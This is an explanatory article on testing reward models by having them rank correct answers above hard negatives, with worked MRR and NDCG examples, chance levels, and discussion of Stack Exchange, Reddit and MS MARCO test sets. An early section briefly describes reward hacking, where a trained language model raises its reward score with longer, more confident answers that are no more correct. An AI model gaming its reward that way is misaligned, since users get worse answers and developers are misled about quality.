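# Testing reward models by ranking correct answers above hard negatives, scored with MRR and NDCG

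## What a reward model does and why its rankings are tested

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns a numerical score for how well the answer responds to the question. Companies and researchers use reward models to build chatbots and other language models (systems that generate text). The scores shape what the finished chatbot writes, so its builders need to know whether good answers get high scores. One way to test this is to mix the correct answers to a question with plausible wrong ones, have the reward model score them all, and check how close to the top the correct answers rank. Researchers usually report the results as mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), two measures from research on search engines.

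Most reward models are language models with a small alteration. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, which is to add one layer that turns the model's internal representation of the whole text into a single number. That text includes both the question and the answer, so the same answer can score high for one question and low for another, at least if the model has learned to use the question.

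A reward model's score has two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the language model is unchanged. It writes N answers to the same question, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a widely cited test of reward models, also mentions a lesser use, filtering training data.

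Errors in a reward model's scores matter most in RLHF, because training pushes the language model towards whatever scores well, including answers that score well by mistake. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) collects findings that reward models can favour long answers and confident-sounding ones. A language model trained against such a reward model can raise its score by writing longer, more confident answers that are no more correct, which researchers call reward hacking.

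### Training on preference pairs

Answer quality has no natural unit, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one. Reward models therefore usually learn from preference pairs, each consisting of a question and two answers, one preferred and one rejected. The preference may come from a paid annotator, the votes of website users or another AI model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating this judgment as ground truth, because two reasonable annotators may disagree and an annotator may prefer a confident answer that is wrong.

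In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2023) took many of their answer pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. They treated the answer with more upvotes as the preferred one in each pair. They acknowledge that votes are a noisy signal, since an answer's position on the page affects how many it gets and already popular answers tend to attract more. They call their model a preference model, but it is a reward model in the ordinary sense.

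Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on a pair and that the training algorithm tries to make smaller. Rosset and colleagues used the margin loss:

loss = max(0, λ − [f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)])

Here x⁺ is the question joined to the preferred answer, x⁻ is the same question joined to the rejected one, f is the score, and λ (lambda) is the margin by which the preferred answer should lead. If the preferred answer leads by λ or more, the loss is zero and the pair does not change the model. Otherwise the loss is λ minus the lead. With a margin of 1, a preferred answer scoring 2.0 and a rejected one scoring 0.8 give a loss of 0. If the rejected answer scores 1.5 instead, the loss is 0.5. If the preferred answer scores 1.5 and the rejected one 2.0, the loss is 1.5.

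The margin can vary between pairs. For human answers, Rosset and colleagues set it to the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of votes, so an answer with 100 upvotes should outscore one with 10 by 1 point, while an answer with 20 should outscore one with 10 by 0.3. Answers written by a language model had no votes, so for those they mostly used a constant margin of 0.25.

A different loss, −log σ(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)), is now more common. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, published in 1952. The function σ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1, and its output here serves as the probability that a judge would prefer x⁺ to x⁻. The loss keeps shrinking as the lead of x⁺ grows but never reaches zero. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta added a margin to this loss for Llama 2, and the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains at larger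 scale.

Either loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same question, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the loss. A score of 3.1 means little by itself. Because the training produces an order, the order is the natural thing to test.

The training also covers only the comparisons that somebody made. On Stack Exchange, almost every answer is at least about the question it was posted under. Rosset and colleagues point out that a model trained on votes alone is therefore never trained on an off-topic answer. It may learn a good deal about what separates popular answers from unpopular ones, but nothing about whether an answer is relevant to the question.

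### Pairwise accuracy, the usual test

Researchers commonly test a reward model with the same set-up used in training, but on pairs the model has not seen. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. A model that guessed at random would get about 50%.

For one such test, Rosset and colleagues used a public set of about 19,500 questions, each with two answers from WebGPT, a language model that OpenAI had equipped to browse the web. Human judges clearly preferred one answer in 17,622 of the pairs. With that many pairs, a model that guessed at random would very rarely score 1.5 percentage points or more away from 50%, so sampling noise is a minor worry. The test's weakness is that the model only has to rank the preferred answer above one other, which the same system wrote for the same question.

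Best-of-N sampling requires more than picking the better of two answers, since the best of sixteen must be ranked above fifteen others. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al.) partly addresses this by giving most questions one right answer and three wrong ones. Guessing scores only 25% on those questions, which leaves more room between a guessing model and a strong one. Two-answer tests are still the common practice, which Gehrmann attributes to the models, many of which produce pairwise comparisons and are therefore benchmarked on them.

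### Ranking among hard negatives

For each question, a ranking test gives the reward model a candidate list of answers. The model scores each answer, and sorting by score gives the ranking. MRR measures how near the top the target answer comes (for instance, the answer with the most upvotes). It is the average, over all questions, of one divided by the target answer's rank. NDCG measures how well the whole list is ordered. It adds up credit for every good answer, with less credit for answers further down, and divides the sum by the highest possible total. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) notes that MRR suits searches for a single correct answer, whereas NDCG can use labels that grade answers as more or less good.

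How much a high rank shows about a reward model depends on the other answers in the list. Suppose somebody asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. A good answer might be to blot up the wine, rinse the jumper in cold water with a little wool detergent and dry it flat. If the other answers are about car batteries and tax returns, a model can rank the good one first just because it mentions wine.

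Another candidate might be an answer written for a similar question, how to get red wine out of a cotton tablecloth. The advice is to stretch the cloth over a bowl and pour boiling water through the stain. This is clear and practical, and readers of the tablecloth question may well have voted for it, but it would ruin the jumper. To mark this answer down, a reward model has to check it against the question rather than judge its polish. One of Rosset and colleagues' principles of relevance is that an answer should not "answer another related question without first answering the question".

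The tablecloth advice is a hard negative, a candidate labelled wrong that resembles a right answer in topic, wording or style. The term comes from the training of search systems, where a "negative" is a text that does not fit the query. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) explains that negatives unrelated to the query make the task too easy, because the model can succeed just by recognising the general topic.

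*Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) reports how the choice of negatives in training affects search models on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions and passages. Models trained with randomly drawn negatives reached an MRR of 0.261, counting only the first ten results. Adding hard negatives from a keyword search raised that to 0.299, and a method that repeatedly searched for passages the model currently confused with the right one raised it to 0.330. These gains come from training search models, not from testing reward models, but they suggest that telling a right text from a similar wrong one is a separate skill that a model does not learn from easy examples.

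Finding hard negatives by hand for thousands of questions would be tedious. One way to automate it is to use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes for a text. The network has learned to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors, so the jumper question and the tablecloth question would lie close together even if one said "get out" and the other "remove". Rosset and colleagues used embeddings to find neighbouring questions and took the answers to those questions as hard negatives, which are called related-question negatives.

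The other way is BM25, a search formula that matches words and dates from work in London in the 1980s and 1990s. For each word of the query, BM25 adds to a document's score the amount

rarity × tf / (tf + k × length factor)

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, k is a constant, often between 1.2 and 2, and the length factor exceeds 1 for documents longer than average. Rare words thus count for more than common ones, and repetition soon stops helping: in a document of average length, with k at 1.2, ten occurrences of a word earn only about twice as much as one. For the jumper question BM25 might return an insurer's page on whether a policy covers red wine stains on wool carpets. The page shares most of the important words and does not help with the jumper, which makes it a BM25 negative.

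BM25 and embeddings have different weaknesses. BM25 needs only one search per question to find negatives, but *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that these negatives are biased towards exact word matches. The search could completely miss a misleading passage that said "merlot" and "sweater". Embeddings would probably find it, but the closer a negative is in meaning to the real answer, the more likely it is to be a good answer that nobody has labelled.

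"Hard" is also relative. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) sorts the wrong answers that a language model might learn from into four grades of difficulty. The easiest are random, unrelated responses, followed by responses to a related but different question, which the paper labels "easy". The two harder grades are incorrect responses to the same question, and the hardest of these are produced when the language model samples with little randomness. The tablecloth advice would count as "easy" on this scale. The scale was developed for training language models, however, and the tablecloth advice may be harder than it suggests for a reward model that has not been trained on off-topic answers. The scale still shows a limit of the test, because a reward model that ranks the wool answer above the cotton one has matched an answer to its question but might still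 miss a mistake in advice about wool.

### A method from search research

Ranking tests come from information retrieval, the study of how to find the documents that fit a query in a large collection. Many search systems work in two stages. A fast program, the retriever, selects a few hundred candidates, and a slower one, the reranker, reads each candidate together with the query and sorts them. Jin and colleagues compare this to best-of-N sampling, in which the language model supplies the candidates and the reward model sorts them. Rerankers and reward models are also built similarly, since both read two texts together and return one number.

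In 2023, Rosset and colleagues treated reward modeling as a case of learning to rank, a standard problem in information retrieval in which a model learns from pairs how to order a set of answers to a question. Search systems mostly rank by relevance, but Rosset and colleagues also wanted useful, thorough and well-supported answers to rank higher. Ranking needs many candidates, and long written answers are scarce. Their Stack Exchange questions had about 3.4 answers each, so they added hard negatives, which brought the lists in their test to more than forty candidates.

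Such borrowing is less common than their similarity would suggest. Gehrmann argues that research on reward models and research on evaluation metrics have developed mostly separately, although both produce programs that read a text and score its quality. ("Metrics" here means programs that grade translations or summaries, not measures such as MRR and NDCG.) Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and traced their citations. Fewer than 10% of the citations went from one field to the other, while almost 40% of those in reward-model papers went to other reward-model papers. The method is rough because it assigns cited papers to a field by words such as "metric" or "reward" in the title or abstract, but the pattern held from year to year.

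A small experiment in the same paper suggests that the separation leads researchers to overlook useful tools. Gehrmann took a benchmark that others had used to test large language models as judges of translations, and ran it on CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters. On the hard English-to-Chinese items, CometKiwi chose the better translation 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger model. It did much worse from Chinese into English, 59% against 77%, so it can't replace GPT-4o in general, but nobody had included it as a baseline. Information retrieval is even more distant. Its journals and conferences never supplied more than 5% of the citations in Gehrmann's sample in any year, which may help explain why two-answer tests became standard for reward models even though search researchers had long scored whole rankings.

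## Building the candidate lists

Rosset and colleagues started from Stack Exchange because its questions come with several answers and a vote count for each. They kept a question only if it had at least two answers, one of them had positive votes, and at least one answer had 30% more upvotes than another. This rule excludes a question whose two answers have 12 and 10 upvotes, since a 20% lead could easily be luck. About 905,000 questions from 159 Stack Exchange sites remained for training, and another 5,500 were used for testing.

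### Finding related questions

For each question, Rosset and colleagues needed other questions that were similar to it but not the same. They measured similarity with ANCE, an embedding model from another Microsoft team. In *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained ANCE to give a search query and the passages that answer it similar vectors. As negatives, they used wrong passages that the model confused with the right ones at that point in training. ANCE measures the similarity of two texts by the dot product of their vectors, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

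Rosset and colleagues computed an ANCE vector for every question in Stack Exchange's public archive. For each question q they then looked up the k = 10 nearest questions q′ that met the condition

q · q′ < t

where t is a threshold they set by hand. The condition may look backwards, since it throws out the most similar questions. But somebody has probably also asked how to remove merlot from a woollen sweater, and good answers to that are good answers to the jumper question. If they went into the list, they would carry the label "wrong". The threshold is there to keep such paraphrases out.

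The last step is to pool all the answers to the ten neighbouring questions. This gives about 40 hard negatives per question.

### Why popular answers make better negatives

To train their own models, Rosset and colleagues drew negatives at random from this pool, with each answer's probability proportional to its upvotes. If the pool holds three answers with 60, 30 and 10 upvotes, a single draw picks the first 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%. This method never picks an answer with no upvotes.

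The weighting keeps a model from picking out the real answer by surface features alone. Popular answers tend to share such features whatever the question, including a certain length, tidy formatting or links to sources. If most of the negatives were hasty two-line replies, a model could use these features to find the real answer without using the question. When the negatives are popular too, the features no longer help, and the model has to match the answer to the question.

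Taking negatives from neighbouring questions helps in a similar way, because a reward model could identify a negative drawn at random from all of Stack Exchange by its length alone. The average answer has about 93 words on Stack Overflow, the programming site, and about 272 on Code Review, where people critique each other's programs.

The weighting probably matters less in the test lists than in training. Ten neighbouring questions with three or four answers each supply only 30 to 40 answers, so a list with 40 negatives must include nearly all of them, even the unpopular ones. The list still contains the best answer to each neighbouring question, so a model that scored only polish could not distinguish the correct answer from about ten other top answers.

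### The test sets

Rosset and colleagues built four test sets this way, one from Stack Exchange and three from forums on Reddit, where users also vote on answers. The Reddit questions come from ELI5, a public dataset named after the forum "Explain Like I'm Five". A fifth set comes from MS MARCO and has BM25 negatives.

| Test set | Questions | Real answers per question | Negatives per question | Source of negatives |
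|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 5,500 | 3.6 | 40 | Related questions |
| Reddit, r/ELI5 | about 20,000 in the three Reddit sets together | 4.6 | 43 | Related questions |
| Reddit, r/Science | (see above) | 6.5 | 42 | Related questions |
| Reddit, r/History | (see above) | 5.3 | 47 | Related questions |
| MS MARCO | 6,900 | 1.1 | about 1,000 | BM25 |

A "real answer" is any answer posted under the question, including an unpopular one. The target answer for MRR is the one with the most upvotes, so ranking another real answer above it lowers the score. Every negative has a relevance of zero, however many votes it got under its own question.

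MS MARCO differs from the other four sets because its candidates are passages from web pages, not replies written to the question. Annotators marked about one passage per question as relevant. A reward model that has learned to prefer helpful, well-organised replies may be poor at ranking paragraphs cut from the middle of a page. A low score on MS MARCO is therefore weaker evidence against a reward model than a low score on the other sets.

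A longer list makes first place harder to reach by luck, but the extra negatives are easier than the ones already there. The tenth-nearest question is a looser match than the nearest, and the 900th passage in a BM25 search may share only a word or two with the query. A list of 1,000 is therefore far less than 25 times as hard as a list of 40, but scoring it takes about 25 times as much compute. A reward model that scores each answer separately has to process about 240,000 candidates for the Stack Exchange set and nearly seven million for MS MARCO.

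Long lists are a bigger problem for listwise scoring, where a language model reads all the candidates together and returns them in order. Rosset and colleagues had GPT-4 rank the Stack Exchange and Reddit lists this way. They report no GPT-4 result for MS MARCO, where it would have had to order a thousand passages at once.

### Keyword search or embeddings

BM25 and embeddings find mostly different texts. Xiong and colleagues found only a 15% overlap between the BM25 negatives used to train a search model and the wrong passages that the trained model ranked highest. On a set of web search queries, at most a quarter of the top 100 documents from ANCE, their embedding-based retriever, were also in BM25's top 100.

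Their case studies show some of the mistakes each method makes. For a query about the most popular food in Switzerland, BM25 returned a page about traditional Mexican dishes. The page matched "most popular" and "food", but mentioned Switzerland only in a list of related questions. ANCE found the Wikipedia article on Swiss cuisine. For a query about how long to hold the bow pose in yoga, ANCE returned a page about how long to hold yoga poses in general, while BM25 found one on the bow pose. ANCE also returned an article on margin in finance for a query about an "active margin", a geology term.

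A BM25 negative mostly tests whether a reward model can avoid being misled by shared words. That should be easy for a modern language model when the passage is as far off as the Mexican one. A negative found with embeddings is more likely to be on nearly the right topic, so the model has to detect the detail that makes it wrong. Reward models are meant to judge finer points than topic, so embeddings look like the better source of negatives for testing them, despite the higher risk of including good answers that nobody has labelled.

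Keyword search can also affect which right answers get into a test. Ahmad, Constant and colleagues (2019), who introduced the *ReQA* benchmark for finding answers in large collections, point out that a dataset built from search results favours answers that search engines can already find. MS MARCO has this bias, since its labelled passages came from pages that Bing returned. The Stack Exchange and Reddit sets avoid it because people wrote the real answers under the question.

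A candidate list built entirely with BM25 will sometimes contain no correct answer. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, BM25's top 1,000 passages included the labelled passage about 81% of the time. Even a perfect reward model will fail on the remaining questions unless the builder adds the missing passages by hand.

### Where to set the threshold

If t is too high, the list includes paraphrases of the correct answer and labels them wrong. If it is too low, the remaining neighbours share little more than a topic and make easy negatives. The right value also depends on the embedding model, because dot products have no fixed scale. A threshold that works for ANCE is no guide to the right threshold for another model.

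Word overlap is a poor way to detect paraphrases. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) tried using two standard measures of it to filter paraphrases out of *CREPE*, a dataset of Reddit questions, about a quarter of which rest on false assumptions. They could not find a good cut-off and left the paraphrases in. In one of their examples, "How is information retained in solid-state memory devices after power is turned off?" and "How do electronics keep memory after you take all power sources away?" ask the same thing with few words in common. Another pair, both about DNA and blood transfusions, looks more similar, but only one of the two questions assumes that the transfused red cells carry DNA, and a good answer to it would have to correct that assumption.

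A threshold on questions also ignores the answers. Two different questions can have the same answer, and comparing the questions won't reveal it. Meghwani, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Hard Negative Mining for Domain-Specific Retrieval in Enterprise Systems*, avoid a fixed threshold by comparing three texts: the query Q, the right document P and the candidate D. They accept D as a hard negative only if

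d(Q, D) < d(Q, P) and d(Q, D) < d(P, D)

where d is the distance between two embeddings. Under the first condition, the candidate must lie closer to the query than the right document does, which makes it tempting. Under the second, it must lie closer to the query than to the right document, which helps to exclude near-copies of the right answer. For a query about deploying a MySQL database in the cloud, the rule might choose a guide to deploying MySQL on a company's own servers. For the jumper question, it should reject advice about merlot and sweaters that recommends cold water and wool detergent, because that text would lie very close to the real answer.

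Meghwani and colleagues at Oracle used the rule to train a reranker on the company's own documents. MRR over the first ten results rose from 0.45 without training to 0.64, compared with 0.54 for BM25 negatives and 0.51 for random ones. The gain also depended on the embeddings, which combined six models. With any one of the six alone, MRR was between 0.51 and 0.55, about the same as with BM25. The rule also leaves some queries without any negative, which is tolerable in training but would shorten or empty the lists in a test.

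### The same idea with two answers

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, used neighbouring questions to build a pairwise test called LLMBar. It has 419 pairs of answers, of which 134 form a subset called Neighbor. They designed it for chatbots acting as judges, but it can also be used to test a reward model by having the model score both answers in each pair.

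For each instruction I in a dataset D, they looked for a similar but different instruction I′:

I′ = argmax sim(I, I″), over all I″ in D with sim(I, I″) < ε

I′ is the instruction with the highest cosine similarity below the cap ε. This is the rule of Rosset and colleagues with k = 1. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one.

Rosset and colleagues tried to make the negatives about as polished as the real answers, while Zeng and colleagues deliberately made the wrong answer more polished. Zeng's group used a fairly weak 7-billion-parameter model to answer the actual instruction I, and took the answer to I′ from a stronger source, such as ChatGPT or a human writer. A judge that goes by fluency will therefore tend to choose the wrong answer.

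Zeng and colleagues then removed the easy pairs. Four judges based on ChatGPT compared the two answers in both orders, which gave eight verdicts per pair, and the pair was discarded if most of the verdicts were right. Finally, the researchers read the remaining pairs themselves and corrected or dropped the faulty ones. In one pair, the instruction was to calculate the surface area of a cube with side 4, and the neighbouring instruction asked how to calculate the surface area of a cube in general. The weak model wrongly answered 144, so they changed it to 96. The competing answer explains the general formula, 6s², at some length but never gives the number.

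It is feasible to read all 134 pairs in LLMBar-Neighbor, but the Stack Exchange lists contain about 220,000 negatives, too many to read in full. But the filtering for LLMBar-Neighbor kept only pairs that confused ChatGPT, so a score on it doesn't show how often a judge errs on ordinary pairs. It also doesn't show how a good answer ranks against forty other answers at once.

### Leakage between training and test data

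A test overstates a model's ability if the model has seen the questions, or near-copies of them, in training. This is hard to avoid with questions from busy forums because people keep asking the same things. Holding out some posts for testing doesn't remove their copies from the training data.

Estimates of the overlap vary widely. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) had crowd workers compare each of 300 validation questions from ELI5, the dataset behind the Reddit test sets, with its seven nearest training questions. The workers found at least one paraphrase for 81% of the 300. Yu and colleagues repeated this with 104 questions and a stricter four-point scale, and found paraphrases for only 23.1%. *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks* (2021), which compared embeddings automatically, also found substantial overlap, but less than 81%. Much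 of the disagreement is over what counts as the same question, and even the crowd workers agreed only modestly with one another.

It is less clear how much the overlap inflates scores. Krishna and colleagues found that their system's search component put the right Wikipedia article first for 17.0% of the questions that an automatic classifier judged to have a paraphrase in the training data, and for 10.4% of the others. But the two groups contain different questions, and the ones that people ask repeatedly may be easier.

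Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a cleaner experiment for *DuReader_retrieval*, a Chinese search benchmark built at Baidu. They used a model to rate the similarity of two questions from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the cut-off for near-copies. They found 566 training questions that resembled 387 of the 6,000 development and test questions (6.45%). They trained a reranker once with the 566 questions and once without, and tested both versions on the same 387. MRR over the first ten results was 0.506 with the near-copies and 0.499 without. The version trained with them put a right passage first for 170 questions (43.93%), compared with 166 (42.89%) for the other, a difference that could be chance. Qiu and colleagues removed the near-copies anyway, which is sensible since it takes almost no effort, but their result gives little reason to think that a few near-copies would change a ranking of reward models.

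Training on the same website may matter more than training on the same question, because a model trained on hundreds of thousands of Stack Exchange posts can predict what the site's voters like. Rosset and colleagues trained their models on Stack Exchange data, and so did the developers of StackLLaMA, one of the two public reward models used for comparison. None of Rosset and colleagues' models were trained on Reddit data, so the Reddit sets are a fairer test of those models. Outsiders often can't tell which websites a commercial model was trained on. Rosset and colleagues raise the possibility that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already been trained on Stack Exchange.

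Ahmad and colleagues recommend testing on a source the model has never trained on. Their own questions draw on Wikipedia, so they advise leaving all of Wikipedia out of the training data, or at least reporting which parts were included. Their main baseline was trained on over a billion question-answer pairs from sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow, so questions from either site would not be a clean test of that model. When using a whole new source is impractical, Krishna and colleagues suggest holding out entire topics, such as keeping all sports questions for the test.

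### An example list

Suppose the question is "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?" and it has two answers, with 40 and 10 upvotes. The search finds four similar questions. To keep the numbers simple, let identical questions have a similarity of 1 and let the threshold be 0.90:

- How can I remove merlot from a woollen sweater? (0.96)
- How do I get red wine out of a white cotton shirt? (0.88)
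- How do I get red wine out of a cotton tablecloth? (0.85)
- How do I stop a wool jumper from shrinking? (0.71)

The merlot question is above the threshold, so it is excluded. The other three questions each supply one negative. A BM25 search adds a fourth, from an insurer's website, although Rosset and colleagues never combined BM25 negatives and negatives from other questions in one list.

| Candidate | Text | Written for | Upvotes | Label |
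|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blot up the wine, rinse the jumper in cold water with a little wool detergent and dry it flat. | This question | 40 | Real answer, target |
| B | Take it to a dry cleaner and point out the stain. | This question | 10 | Real answer |
| C | Stretch the cloth over a bowl and pour boiling water through the stain. | Cotton tablecloth | 60 | Related-question negative |
| D | Soak it overnight in oxygen bleach, then wash it hot. | White cotton shirt | 30 | Related-question negative |
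| E | Wash it cool on the wool cycle and never tumble-dry it. | Shrinking jumper | 10 | Related-question negative |
| F | Our policy covers red wine stains on wool carpets but not on a wool jumper or other clothes. | Insurance customers | None | BM25 negative |

A model that had learned only what voters like might well rank C first. One that matched words would rank F first, because it is the only candidate that contains "red", "wine", "wool" and "jumper". C and D deal with the right stain on the wrong fabric, while E deals with the right garment but omits the stain. The ideal order is A, then B, then the four negatives in any order, because they have the same label.

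## Computing MRR and NDCG and finding their chance levels

Suppose two reward models, X and Y, each score the six candidates for the question about red wine and the wool jumper. Sorting by score gives these orders:

| Rank | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B (dry cleaner) | C (cotton tablecloth) |
| 2 | C (cotton tablecloth) | A (cold water and wool detergent) |
| 3 | D (white cotton shirt) | B (dry cleaner) |
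| 4 | A (cold water and wool detergent) | D (white cotton shirt) |
| 5 | E (shrinking jumper) | E (shrinking jumper) |
| 6 | F (insurance policy) | F (insurance policy) |

Model X ranks a real answer first, but it puts two answers about cotton above the voters' favourite. Model Y ranks the boiling-water answer first, followed by both real answers in the right order. Which model scores higher depends on the metric and on details of it that are easy to overlook.

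### Mean reciprocal rank

For Q questions, MRR is the average of the reciprocal ranks:

MRR = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_Q) / Q

where r₁ is the rank of the right answer to the first question, and so on. If a model ranks the right answer second on one question, first on another and fifth on a third, its MRR is (0.5 + 1 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.57.

The formula doesn't specify which answer's rank to use when a question has several correct answers. Ahmad and colleagues use the first correct answer in the list, which suits their benchmark because any correct answer will do. For example, the question "How tall is Mount Olympus?" occurs twice in their data, once with an answer about Greece and once with an answer about Cyprus, and they accept both. Rosset and colleagues use the answer with the most upvotes.

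The two definitions give different scores on the wine question. Under the first, Model X scores 1, because B is a real answer, and Model Y scores 1/2. Under the second, only A counts, so Model X scores 1/4 and Model Y still scores 1/2. The first definition measures whether a model can find an answer to the question, while the second also measures whether it agrees with the voters. A score under the second definition is never higher than under the first, so MRRs from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same definition. On MS MARCO, which has about one labelled passage per question, the two definitions give almost the same score.

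### Normalized discounted cumulative gain

For NDCG, each candidate has a gain, a number for how good it is. The discounted cumulative gain (DCG) is the sum

DCG = g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + g₃/log₂(4) + …

where g₁ is the gain of the candidate ranked first, g₂ that of the second, and so on. A candidate in first place keeps its whole gain. In second place it keeps 63%, in third 50% and in fourth 43%. This discount is much gentler than that of MRR, which leaves 25% at rank 4 and 2.5% at rank 40, where NDCG still leaves 19%.

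NDCG is the DCG divided by the DCG of the ideal order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. To compute it for the wine question, let A have grade 2, B grade 1 and the four negatives grade 0. With linear gain, the gain is simply the grade:

- Ideal order: 2 + 1 × 0.631 = 2.631
- Model X: 1 + 2 × 0.431 = 1.861, so NDCG = 1.861 / 2.631 = 0.71
- Model Y: 2 × 0.631 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.762, so NDCG = 1.762 / 2.631 = 0.67

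With exponential gain, the gain is 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1. This gives A a gain of 3 and leaves B at 1 and the negatives at 0:

- Ideal order: 3 + 1 × 0.631 = 3.631
- Model X: 1 + 3 × 0.431 = 2.292, so NDCG = 0.63
- Model Y: 3 × 0.631 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.393, so NDCG = 0.66

Model X scores higher with linear gain and Model Y scores higher with exponential gain, although neither model's ranking of the answers has changed. Researchers use both versions. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), a study of search systems, uses linear gain. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether reward models can predict individual users' preferences, uses exponential gain.

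### Turning votes into gains

Answers on Stack Exchange and Reddit have votes instead of grades, so the test builder needs a rule for turning votes into gains. Rosset and colleagues set the gain of every hard negative to 0 but do not state the gains they gave the real answers, so their NDCG figures are hard to reproduce exactly. The wine question shows how much the choice of gains can matter. The last column gives the average NDCG of a random order.

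| Rule | Gains of A and B | Model X | Model Y | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All real answers count the same | 1 and 1 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Base-10 logarithm of votes | 1.6 and 1 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Grades, linear gain | 2 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Grades, exponential gain | 3 and 1 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Number of votes | 40 and 10 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Model X wins as long as A is worth less than about 2.5 times B. It looks far better than chance under the first rule but no better than chance under the last.

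Using the vote count directly as the gain is simple, and a site's overall popularity doesn't affect the score, because doubling every vote count leaves NDCG unchanged. But votes are very uneven. In the Stack Overflow training data, answers average 9.5 upvotes with a standard deviation of 61.6, so a few must have hundreds. If one of these competes with three decent answers, it has nearly all the gain, and NDCG depends almost entirely on its position. Exponential gain would be unusable here, because an answer with 40 votes would have a gain of about 2⁴⁰, or roughly a trillion.

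Downvotes cause another problem. About 680 of the roughly 20,000 answers in Rosset and colleagues' held-out Stack Exchange data had more downvotes than upvotes. If their gains were negative, a model would score higher by ranking them below answers to a different question. That may be right for dangerous answers, but it is an odd default when an answer is merely unpopular.

Taking the logarithm of the upvote count reduces the influence of very popular answers. Rosset and colleagues used a logarithm to set the margins in training, so it is a natural choice for the gains too, though they may not have used it there. Without adjustment, an answer with one upvote gets a gain of 0, the same as a hard negative. Adding a constant before taking the logarithm, and setting a small positive minimum for real answers, would avoid this.

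### What a random order scores

In a random order, the target answer is equally likely to land at each of the n ranks. Its expected reciprocal rank is therefore the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/n:

chance level of MRR = H_n / n, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For the six wine candidates, H₆ is 2.45 and the chance level is 0.41. The sum H_n grows slowly, reaching about 4.4 at n = 44 and 7.5 at n = 1,000, so the chance level falls almost in inverse proportion to the length of the list.

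This formula is for a single target. If any of m real answers will do, as in Ahmad and colleagues' definition, the chance level rises to

m / (n − m + 1) × (H_n − H_{m−1})

where H₀ is 0. For the wine question, with m = 2, that gives 0.58. With four real answers among 44 candidates it gives 0.25, compared with 0.10 for a single target. A model that scored 0.25 would thus be guessing under one definition and doing clearly better than guessing under the other.

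NDCG starts much higher. The expected discount of a candidate in a random order is the average of all n discounts, so the expected DCG is that average times the sum of all the gains. Dividing by the ideal DCG gives the chance level. With one real answer among five candidates, the average discount is

(1 + 0.631 + 0.5 + 0.431 + 0.387) / 5 = 0.59

and the ideal DCG is 1, so guessing scores 0.59. The chance level of MRR for the same list is 0.46. The worst possible NDCG isn't zero either, because a right answer in last place still keeps 39% of its gain.

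An NDCG that seems to show moderate agreement can be no better than chance, as Ma and colleagues' results show. They ranked six reward models by accuracy on a benchmark, ranked them again by how well they guided a language model, and used NDCG to measure how well the two rankings agreed. They were ranking reward models instead of answers, but the arithmetic is the same. With exponential gain and six grades, the best model has a gain of 63 and the worst a gain of 1, and a random order scores about 0.70 on average. Two older benchmarks scored between 0.66 and 0.70, no better than a random order.

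Their own benchmark scored higher, with an NDCG of 0.92 when the reward models chose the best of 16 answers. But it ranked the second-best reward model last. The NDCG stayed high because the benchmark ranked the best model first, and that model accounts for more than half of the total gain. Spearman's correlation, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones, was only 0.26.

### What relevance alone can score

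A random order is a low bar for a reward model. A higher reference level is the expected score of a model that detects relevance perfectly but whose scores are otherwise unrelated to votes. This model ranks all m real answers above all the negatives and orders the real answers at random. The target is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m, so the expected reciprocal rank is H_m / m.

For the wine question this is (1 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.75. The table gives both chance levels for Rosset and colleagues' test sets, calculated from average list lengths. The chance level of NDCG is a range because the gains are unknown. The lower figure applies if the target has nearly all the gain, and the higher one if all real answers have equal gain.

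| Test set | MRR, random order | NDCG, random order | MRR, relevance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 0.10 | 0.27 to 0.40 | 0.55 |
| r/ELI5 | 0.09 | 0.26 to 0.43 | 0.48 |
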